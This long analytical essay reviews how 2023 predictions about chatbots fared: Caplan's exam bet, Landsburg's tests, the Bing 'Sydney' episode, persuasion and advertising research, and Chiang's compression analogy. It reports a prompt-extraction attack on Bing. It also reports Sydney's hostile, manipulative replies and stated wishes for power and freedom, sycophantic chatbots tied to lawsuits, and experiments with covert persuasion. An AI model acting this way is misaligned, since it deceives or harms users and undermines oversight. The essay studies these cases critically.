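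Some readers thought the new exam was easy and rewarded agreement with Caplan, and the criticism had some merit. GPT-4 got full marks on a question with a right answer, which asked for the population above which a pandemic lockdown costs more than it saves. But it lost marks on universal basic income partly because it hadn't recognised that the "real point" of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. One reader wondered whether the next generation of AI would do well by predicting how to flatter its graders. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT towards replies that human raters preferred, so this comment came closer to the alignment problem than either of Caplan's posts.

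Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me," but he did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. At those odds the bet was worth between −$400 and −$350 to him, at least $800 less than the $450 he might have claimed in January. His odds implied that an AI had roughly a nine in ten chance of an A on each exam. He consoled himself that high inflation was eroding the value of what he would owe. A reader of his newsletter, Bet On It, pointed out that the terms already allowed for inflation, so only an unexpected rise could help him.

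### What a base rate can say about an exception

A reader objected under the original bet that if 95 of every 100 new technologies disappoint, a person who always predicts disappointment will be right 95 times but miss all five that matter. The rule would still be very profitable for a bettor, since 100 even bets of $500 would net $45,000. But Caplan was using it to answer a question about one particular technology.

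His record shows how good the rule can be. In April 2023 he told The Guardian that he had won all 23 of his settled bets, "almost always betting against drama" (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023). He had argued in 2020 on Econlib, an economics site, that such a streak is "almost all signal". He was right that luck can't explain it, since someone tossing coins would win 23 times in a row about once in eight million attempts. But someone with a 95% chance of winning each bet would still lose at least one of the 23 more than two times in three, and one defeat in 24 is about what his base rate predicts. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), Caplan expected to lose "almost surely" one day because he meant to keep betting.

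So losing to Barnett wouldn't refute the 95% figure. Caplan's mistake was to rely on that base rate without adjusting it for evidence about the particular case. Starting from 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 that AI will disappoint. To end up 85–90% sure of the opposite, as Caplan did, he needed evidence between 108 and 171 times more likely if AI was an exception than if it was not. An A within three months, from a program he had expected to get a C that year, could reasonably count as that strong. But weaker evidence was already available in January. Programs had gone from barely handling English to a D in ten years, and Barnett, who offered the bet, studied AI trends for a living.

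Even people who followed the trend closely could forecast badly. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had separately bet that AI would progress slowly, and one of them later admitted that "my AI timelines were simply too long" in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

### Steven Landsburg's exam

On 4 April 2023, the day after Caplan announced the top mark, Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, reported the opposite result in *ChatGPT fails economics*, a post on his blog, The Big Questions. Commenters told him to try GPT-4, and some pointed to Caplan's results. Landsburg then gave GPT-4 nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course and published the marks in another post, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

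| Exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan's labour economics midterm | 31 out of 100 | 73 out of 100 |
| Caplan's economic policy midterm | not tried | 74 out of 90 |
| Landsburg's nine questions | 0 out of 90 | 4 out of 90 |

In one of Landsburg's questions, roughly, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price, and you would enjoy either equally. Which should you buy if you care about society's gain? GPT-4 chose the pear, on the grounds that competitive markets are efficient. The correct answer is the apple. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more, whereas a monopolist charges more than that cost. If both sell for $1, the extra pear uses $1 of resources and the extra apple perhaps 60 cents.

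In another question, 100 people queue each day for raspberries at a controlled price, and the government starts giving them free coffee. Each cup costs $1 to provide and is worth 75 cents to the person drinking it. GPT-4 subtracted the value from the cost and put the social cost at $25. But free coffee attracts more people to the queue, which grows until the extra waiting cancels out the value of the coffee, so the social cost is the full $100.

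In both cases GPT-4 gave the answer that a student who had read the textbook quickly would give. Caplan's questions mostly required a sound statement of a standard idea, or of something Caplan or an author he had assigned believed. GPT-4 got full marks on one about Landsburg's views on immigration. Even on Caplan's exam, it did badly on the car mechanics question, where it had to reason from the stated assumptions, so its performance on the two exams was more similar than the total scores suggest.

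Caplan and Landsburg also marked differently. Caplan gave 2 marks out of 10 for a correct label with no explanation. Landsburg gave nothing for a correct calculation of an amusement park's profit, because students should be able to do that before starting his course. Nor did he give any marks for the conclusion that cashews were not a Giffen good (one that people buy more of when its price rises), because GPT-4 gave no argument for it. That conclusion does follow from another of his questions if the shopper buys only two goods. Landsburg's own work also needed corrections, since he had left a condition out of one question and made an arithmetic error in its answer. He published no student marks for the nine questions, so readers can't convert GPT-4's 4 out of 90 into a grade.

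Landsburg thought his students could stop worrying that AI would overtake them "anytime soon". A high mark on Caplan's exam shows that a model can explain ordinary economics about as well as a good undergraduate, but a low mark on Landsburg's shows that in 2023 this ability didn't extend to problems where the familiar explanation leads to the wrong answer. Neither mark is much evidence of how well a model would do work outside exams, where the questions aren't set in advance.

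### Later models

Tabarrok, the judge in Caplan's bet, tried some of Landsburg's questions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. In Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024), he describes how it chose the wrong fruit on one problem and found the right one only after several rounds of leading questions. That is little help to anyone who doesn't already know the answer. That August, Landsburg wrote in *What Aspiring Economists Aren't Being Taught* (2024) that the latest ChatGPT still couldn't solve the fruit problem. Most of his students could, but hardly any of the lawyers, accountants and scientists he had tried it on.

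Neither professor appears to have published a test of a newer model, and a result from August 2024 is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The evidence since then is indirect. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026) reports that law professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in spring 2025, and its grades ranged from A+ to B. At Brown University in March 2026, 40 of the 86 students who took a closed-book midterm in mathematical economics at home scored 100, in what Fortune (2026) called the largest known AI cheating scandal in the Ivy League. The average was 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, even though the professor had made the exam harder than usual. In May 2023, Caplan had written that any exam not taken in person would become "a farce" (quoted in Managerial Econ's *How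 will AI change Education and Computer Science?*, 2023).

Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, went well beyond saying that AI could pass exams. He said in October 2026 that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff who had or were working towards doctorates. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did. This is one man's judgement, and many of his former colleagues disliked it, but he knows the council's work.

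### The verdicts

Caplan does not appear to have conceded. His prediction cannot yet be judged, because he has until January 2029 to set the six exams and nobody has announced a result. He will almost certainly lose, though, and his best chance of winning is probably a dispute over grading. Forecasters on Manifold gave him a 7% chance in February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

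The base-rate method served Caplan well over two decades of bets, but it misled him about AI, whose progress he could have looked up. He still uses it to predict AI's effect on the economy. He told The Guardian that GPT-4 had made him expect larger and sooner economic effects than before, but that ten times "very little" might still not be huge. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. Other economists have since bet money on similar doubts, including Benjamin Moll in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

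He applies the same scepticism to extinction, with less justification. He described the argument to the newspaper as a claim that a self-improving AI would become infinitely intelligent in an instant, and replied that nothing has ever been infinite. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot doesn't depend on such a leap. A base rate doesn't help much here either, because people can only look back on a record of having survived. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan accepted that AI had developed much faster than most people expected since 2017, when he first bet against extinction with Yudkowsky. He then paid a new opponent, Greg Colburn, $250. Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

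## Journalists and the Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney

Caplan and Landsburg tested chatbots on questions that had right answers. In February 2023, journalists instead had long, open-ended conversations with the chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and came away far more alarmed than either economist. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, the model that earned an A on Caplan's midterm a few weeks later.

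### From launch to limits in eleven days

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February and gradually let people in from a waiting list. Its chat window could search the web and summarise the results, but not reliably. Dmitri Brereton checked the launch demonstration and found that Bing had made up many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies' financial accounts. In *Bing*, a roundup of the first week's reports, Willison (2023) was baffled that nobody at Microsoft had checked the examples.

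Users then began to post their arguments with Bing. On 12 February one of them asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film, which had opened in December 2022, wasn't out yet. When the user pointed out that it was 2023, Bing insisted it was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and eventually wrote "You have not been a good user" and demanded an apology.

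Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posed as an OpenAI developer and got Bing to print its hidden instructions, which included its codename, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it. He posted the instructions online. When he later asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, it searched the web, found his posts, called him a potential threat and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him.

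Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, had just told readers that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. On the evening of 14 February he talked to its chatbot for two hours. He asked about its codename and its rules, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds the desires they hide. The chatbot said it wanted, among other things, to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour it said that it was Sydney and that it loved him. Roose replied that he was happily married, and it told him that he wasn't. He asked for help buying a rake, which it gave before returning to the subject of love.

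Willison published his roundup the next day and wrote that he had been laughing out loud at the examples. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gathered screenshots in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, with von Hagen's exchange first and the *Avatar* quarrel second. He was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have trained the model. At about the same time, Microsoft published its own account of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. The company reported that 71% of users' ratings of the answers were a thumbs up, and admitted that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or slip into a tone its designers hadn't intended.

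Roose's column appeared on 16 February with the full transcript and made the newspaper's front page. On 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day. Some users complained, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and sixty, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

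### How a long conversation drifts

Before each reply, the model behind Bing's chatbot received only text, which consisted of Microsoft's hidden instructions, the conversation so far, and any web pages that Bing had just retrieved. It then predicted what would plausibly come next. The instructions made up most of the text at the start of a chat, but two hours later they were a small part of it, and much of the rest was the chatbot's own earlier replies. One odd reply therefore made another more likely, because the model was now continuing a conversation in which the chatbot had already been odd.

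Microsoft gave two causes, both consistent with this. A very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model tends to mirror the user's tone.

Some invented numbers show why length matters so much. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of going astray at each turn and never comes back once it has. The chance that it has gone astray by turn *T* is

1 − 0.99^*T*,

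which is about 5% after five turns and 40% after fifty. A five-turn chat would contain, on average, 0.15 turns of strange talk, and a fifty-turn chat about eleven. The conversation is ten times as long and has more than seventy times as much strangeness in it. Microsoft's cap was crude, but on these assumptions it would have removed nearly all of the problem.

The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that a chatbot never returns to its usual manner, because ChatGPT usually did. Willison guessed from the leaked instructions that Microsoft had relied on written rules and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. One rule was that replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and he joked that it was certainly working. A commenter on Hubinger's post went further and guessed that Bing was an early GPT-4 that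 Microsoft had hurriedly trained to imitate sample dialogues. Such a model will continue any dialogue in the style it finds, including a vicious argument between two people on the internet. A model trained on human feedback tends to return to its usual manner, whatever came before.

Microsoft confirmed in March that the model was a version of GPT-4. The commenter took this as proof of the whole theory, but Microsoft had not described the training in enough detail to show what the training had left out.

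Bing's web search created a feedback loop that ChatGPT didn't have. Bing could find what people had written about Sydney and put it in front of the model, as it did with von Hagen's posts, so a user who asked about Sydney was also giving the model new material for playing that character.

### A role, or a fault that grows with the model

McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, went through Roose's transcript and compared the chatbot to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever a partner proposes and adds to it. When Roose asked for its codename, the chatbot refused to give it, as instructed. He then asked whether it was Sydney, and it replied "How did you know that?", as characters in stories do when someone guesses their secret. When he first raised the shadow self, it answered that it was just a chat mode and probably didn't have one. Roose encouraged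 it to be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, added that this was just an experiment, and only then produced the wishes that alarmed so many readers.

This explains the first hour very well. The second hour is harder to explain, because Roose tried to change the subject and the chatbot kept returning to his marriage. The man who wanted cinema times hadn't asked for role-play either. McGregor's account can cover these cases only if "role" means whatever script the model is following, whether or not the user chose it. That reading is less comforting, because it means the chatbot can give people drama they didn't ask for.

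Hubinger offered what he called the scary hypothesis. Microsoft had described Bing's model as more powerful than ChatGPT's, so it might have been larger, and it might be harder to train larger models not to behave as if they had aims of their own. An Anthropic study he had helped write found some evidence for this, as larger models were more likely to express a wish for power or self-preservation.

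McGregor's account explains where the words came from, while Hubinger's concerns whether developers can reliably stop them. The hurried training looks like the better explanation of why Bing was so much worse than ChatGPT. OpenAI released the finished GPT-4 a month later, and Roose, who tested dozens of chatbots over the following year, found nothing that came close to Sydney. If size alone had made the behaviour hard to remove, it should have persisted. But this evidence concerns what chatbots write in ordinary use, so it can't show whether training removed the tendency or only its most visible signs. That was the part of Hubinger's question that mattered for later and larger models.

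Sydney is also better evidence than the sums invested in AI that competition led a company to skimp on safety. The commenter pointed out that ChatGPT was barely ten weeks old when Microsoft launched its rival to Google, so Microsoft had too little time to build a feedback programme like OpenAI's. This is an inference from the dates, though a strong one.

### Was it only a provoked fault?

The episode can be read as minor. Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the further a user teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. Microsoft said only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. On this reading, a reporter spent two hours provoking a test version, the company dealt with the problem within three days, and a front-page story portrayed a prediction program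 as a jilted lover. That would make it a strong example of the tech panic thesis, which holds that alarm over new technology follows a cycle driven by media and advocates.

Some of this is right. Sydney could not act on anything it wrote, and nobody has shown that it had wishes. Roose himself wrote that it was not sentient.

But "provoked" doesn't fit the *Avatar* quarrel, and the problem seems to have begun before Roose took an interest in it. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with another robot, and that when Gupta mentioned reporting it, it replied that nobody would listen. *Fortune* couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft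 confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature with that codename in India since late 2020. Scott had told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta seems to have already discovered them outside the lab, but the support representative who answered had no idea what the complaint was about.

The defence that only an unusual user would run into the fault is also weak. A product for the general public will have unusual users, including people who are lonely, unwell or angry, and they may be the most likely to talk to it for two hours. Roose was a reporter on deadline who knew how the program worked, and he still slept badly afterwards.

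### What the journalists took and what they added

Roose's questions depended on the work of others. He could guess the codename because people like von Hagen had already extracted it, and Hubinger had posted a longer list of misbehaviour online before the column appeared. The journalists reached a much larger audience and got a reply from a senior executive. They also published the complete transcript, so McGregor and others could test rival explanations against the whole conversation instead of a few screenshots.

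Roose explained Sydney as a program that had picked up its lines from fiction about machines, and so did Ezra Klein when he wrote about the conversation ten days later. Neither asked Hubinger's question, which was whether the next model would be harder to correct.

Roose added a worry missing from Hubinger's post, which had concentrated on the chatbot's hostility. He no longer thought that factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He feared that they would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and might one day do dangerous things themselves. Alignment researchers had long feared that machines would act dangerously on their own. But a chatbot could persuade someone to cause harm without having any plans of its own, as long as the person believed it.

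### Klein's question: whom does the chatbot serve?

Klein, a *New York Times* columnist and podcaster, found the transcript less eerie than others did. In *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (Klein, 2023), published on 26 February, he argued that Roose had wanted a strange conversation and that Sydney had predicted this and supplied one. Portside reposted the column in full as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* Klein borrowed the alignment researchers' vocabulary and described their standard example, a machine that destroys the world to make paper clips. He then raised a "more banal, and perhaps more pressing" problem: "Who will these machines serve?"

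Klein thought chatbots would serve whoever paid for them. Search advertising makes a great deal of money, so Microsoft had put a chatbot into search even though it was poorly suited to the job. Roose had called Sydney persuasive and borderline manipulative, and Klein thought those words described advertising well too. He was less frightened of Sydney than of a Bing that knew a great deal about him and was "coolly trying to manipulate" him for the highest bidder. He would rather pay a monthly fee, but he doubted that the market would solve the problem, since a service funded by advertising might collect more data and so build better systems. He wanted governments to decide what AI may do before the winning companies became too rich to regulate.

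The leaked instructions support him on a point he didn't mention. One allowed Sydney to search for "helpful products or services advertisements" after giving an answer.

Klein's reading of the conversation is weaker. If Sydney was serving Roose, it is hard to see why it wouldn't drop the subject of his marriage, and the man who wanted to see *Avatar* got nothing he had asked for. Microsoft didn't want those conversations either. Alignment researchers worry about cases like these, in which a system serves neither its owner nor its user. Klein's question becomes more pressing than that worry only when a company can control its chatbot. He assumed that companies soon would, and he was largely right about Sydney, which Microsoft had begun to restrain before his column appeared. The following month, in a column about extinction, Klein moved much closer to the researchers' fears.

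### Tame chatbots and flattering ones

A year after the conversation, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose thought that companies had gone too far in fixing their chatbots. He wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that its rivals had stripped out anything like a strong personality. Chatbots were summarising documents rather than "going rogue and seducing users en masse", and the complaint he heard most was that they were boring. He approved of what Microsoft had done but regretted the scale of the backlash, and suggested that companies might need to loosen their controls a little. He noted that smaller firms such as Replika and Character.AI had built businesses on chatbots with personality.

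This was a fair description of the big companies' products in February 2024, but a poor guide to 2025. Roose had called the leading chatbots "obsequious dorks", as if obsequiousness were a form of dullness, but it turned out to be the next danger.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it, because the chatbot had started to flatter users and endorse almost anything they proposed. The company explained that it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback. Bing's 71% approval rating in the week of Sydney should have been a warning about that kind of measure, since a high average can hide a few terrible conversations, and people may give a thumbs up to a reply that is bad for them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, traces the trouble to before that update. In March 2025 Altman and other company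 leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

Lawsuits followed, some over deaths. A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to try to kill himself (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. That same week eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate complaints with largely the same text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

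These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so some of them would fall ill or die by suicide in any week even if the chatbot had no effect, and a list of cases can't show whether it raises the number. OpenAI's own statement is better evidence that something goes wrong. In August 2025, commenting on the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents had sued the company, OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions", where parts of the safety training may degrade. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* quotes the statement at greater length. Microsoft had said much the same about Bing in its first week. The models and their training were different, and Bing was menacing while ChatGPT was too agreeable, but both became less reliable in long conversations.

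Roose's 2024 judgement was therefore accurate at the time, but wrong if readers took it to mean that the problem was over. His 2023 fear that chatbots would persuade people to do harmful things can't be scored, because he gave no date or number. The plaintiffs are now asking courts to find that chatbots have done this.

### How persuasive is a chatbot?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured persuasion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people in the role of the person to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes in the first experiment. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated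 to politics.

The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than they did, and it beat professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

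The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

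Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All of these people had agreed to discuss a set topic, but Klein and Roose were worried about a chatbot that people use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and let them use the chatbot normally for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot,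 and one of those groups finished with a single openly persuasive conversation on the same topic.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift in the vote could easily be chance, although the shift in the broader attitude measure was just large enough to count as statistically significant. One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. To estimate the effect on people whom the message did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the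 average effect by the 51-point increase in the share of people who had met the argument:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark is a much weaker argument than a discussion. The covert mentions typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users also noticed something, and were a little more likely to call the chatbot biased and a little less willing to keep using it.

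Persuasion was easier in the experiment than in real life in some ways, since few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to keep chatting. It was harder in other ways, because the researchers deliberately gave the model restrained instructions, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to.

Together the two studies make Roose's fear more specific. A chatbot can be extremely persuasive when someone is absorbed in a long conversation about the issue, but it has little effect when it slips in hints. Roose's two-hour conversation was of the absorbing kind, although Sydney did not persuade him of anything. Neither study shows much about people in a mental health crisis who confide in a chatbot every night for months. Most of the lawsuits concern such people, and no ethical experiment could put volunteers in their position.

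### The advertisements arrive

Klein predicted that "the age of free, fun demos will end" and that the technology would then become whatever made money. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. It reached a rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The subscriptions that Klein preferred also exist. So the prediction held up, and people who can't or won't pay use a free service that depends on advertisers.

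Whether the advertisements manipulate anyone depends on where the company puts them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people shopped for products, and the researchers randomly chose one in five to be sponsored. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored product 20% of the time. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored products first, people chose them 26.8% of the time, which wasn't clearly more than with an ordinary search page. When the chatbot talked the products up, more than half of people chose one. When the researchers also told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored", the figure fell only slightly, to 55.5%.

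Placement had little effect and conversation had a large one, so OpenAI's present design matters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a language model is used to pick advertisements that might suit the chat, while a separate system writes the replies. ChatGPT's advertisements are therefore closer to the sponsored list than to the salesman, but they do use what the user has just confided, which is half of what Klein feared.

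The other half of Klein's concern, that a chatbot's own answers might favour whoever has paid, cannot yet be judged. He put it as a question and gave no date, and OpenAI keeps advertising separate from answers, though it could reverse that choice. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* repeats Klein's argument in light of the advertising business and warns that time is running out to steer AI away from private exploitation. In the shopping experiment, the label that regulators usually ask for hardly helped, so a rule requiring only disclosure would probably do little if OpenAI ended that separation.

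## Noam Chomsky and Ted Chiang on what chatbots could not do

Roose and Klein worried that chatbots would influence people too well. In the same weeks, two widely read essays warned that people were overestimating the technology. Ted Chiang, an award-winning science fiction writer who studied computer science, published "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" in *The New Yorker* on 9 February 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SF Writer Ted Chang*. On 8 March, as Fortune reported that day, *The New York Times* ran "The False Promise of ChatGPT" by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. Unlike Caplan, who had doubted that ChatGPT could do well in his exams, Chiang and Chomsky doubted that a good mark would show any understanding.

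### The photocopier and the JPEG

Chiang began with a fault in a Xerox photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan that gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms measured 14.13. To save memory, the machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and its software had treated the three labels as the same. The copy was crisp, so it did not look wrong.

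The machine was using lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some information and estimates the missing parts when someone opens the file. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is also lossy. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, restores every detail.

Chiang argues that training similarly compresses the web's vast amount of text into a much smaller set of numbers, which keep most of the information but lose the exact words. When a user asks a question, the model reconstructs an approximate answer in fluent sentences, which hides the loss. Its invented facts, or "hallucinations", are like the wrong room sizes on the floor plan. In a passage reproduced by Mishra (2023) in *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web*, Chiang adds that the loss makes ChatGPT look cleverer. People would think of it as a search engine if it quoted web pages word for word, but because it rephrases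 them, it seems like a student who has understood the material.

Chiang saw that good compression might require understanding, and he tested the idea with arithmetic. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of addition and store a small calculator program that can regenerate every answer. If GPT-3 had compressed the web's sums this way, it would have learned to add. It nearly always got two-digit sums right, but its accuracy fell to about 10% with five digits. Most such sums appear nowhere on the web, so it hadn't simply memorised answers, but it hadn't learned to carry the one either. Chiang concluded that its fluent essays on subjects such as economics probably didn't reflect real knowledge.

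### How good is the analogy?

Chiang's comparison has more mathematical support than some of his critics allowed. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that prediction and lossless compression are essentially the same task. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, a program can store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a 50% probability takes one bit, and a word with a one in a thousand probability takes about ten. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file. But in the paper's tests, language models also compressed data other than text impressively well, if one ignores the size of the model itself, and a mere copy of the web's sentences shouldn't be able to do that.

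A week after Chiang's essay, the blog Computational Complexity, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), suggested orange juice as a better comparison. There are many equally good ways to write an encyclopaedia article, and the one on Wikipedia is a random example of them. Let *K* be the length of the shortest program that produces that exact article. That length splits roughly into two parts:

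*K* ≈ |*p*| + log₂ *m*,

where |*p*| is the length of a program describing the set of all *m* suitable articles, and log₂ *m* is the number of bits needed to pick one of them. Ideally, a chatbot keeps the first part and throws away the second, as a juice company removes the water. It then adds fresh randomness and produces a different article that is just as good.

This is right about wording, where the lost details don't matter, but it works less well for facts, because a room has only one correct area. A reader made much the same point under the post, arguing that the "original picture" in Chiang's analogy is the knowledge in the text, not its exact characters.

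Yann Le Du, in Better Programming's *ChatGPT is not just lossy compression*, preferred to compare a language model to a professor who has read a great deal and gives a shorter, imperfect version of it in lectures. Students can question a professor and ask them to check the sources again, which nobody can do with a JPEG. Chatbots later gained access to search engines and calculators. In a January 2025 interview, *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem (Crockett, 2025)*, Chiang replied that putting reliable tools "under the control of an unreliable program" doesn't make the program reliable.

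### Training a model on its own output

In a passage quoted by the blog kottke.org, Chiang also predicted that OpenAI would have "made every effort to exclude" text written by ChatGPT or another language model from GPT-4's training data. He reasoned that a JPEG gets worse each time it is resaved, like a photocopy of a photocopy. If OpenAI did exclude such text, that would support his analogy. As a test of quality, he suggested that if a company won't train its next model on a chatbot's output, the output may not be good enough for the public either.

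OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks later but declined to describe how it had built the dataset. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did disclose that most of the data ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's launch, so there was hardly any ChatGPT text to exclude. OpenAI also used some model-written text later in training. It had GPT-4 look for invented claims in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them, then used the pairs to train its reward model. But Chiang was talking about the main body of training text, so his prediction cannot yet be judged.

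Ted Chiang suggested judging a language model by whether a company would train a new model on its text, a test that now counts against his view. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced by its R1 model. By August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) had described synthetic data, meaning AI-generated data, as an established answer to the growing demand for training material.

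Chiang was still right that repeated copying does damage. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this degradation, known as model collapse, mainly to a steady loss of information about the real data.

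The damage depends on what happens to the old data. Suppose a model is estimating a single quantity, and each new batch of data adds an independent error with variance *v*. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after *n* generations the variance is *nv*. If the new batch joins the old ones instead, it makes up only 1/*n* of the total and shifts the estimate by only 1/*n* of its error. The variance is then

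*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*v*. After ten generations, replacing the data gives 10*v* and accumulating it gives 1.55*v*.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same contrast in trained models, which no longer collapsed when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data. Too much synthetic data can still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), and even in the simple calculation the error grows by more than half. Laboratories can also select what they reuse. When a program can check the answer to a maths problem, keeping only the correct solutions adds information that the model's raw output lacked, which resaving a JPEG never does.

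### Arithmetic three years later

Chiang's arithmetic example has held up better than his test of quality. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two random numbers and give only the answer, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

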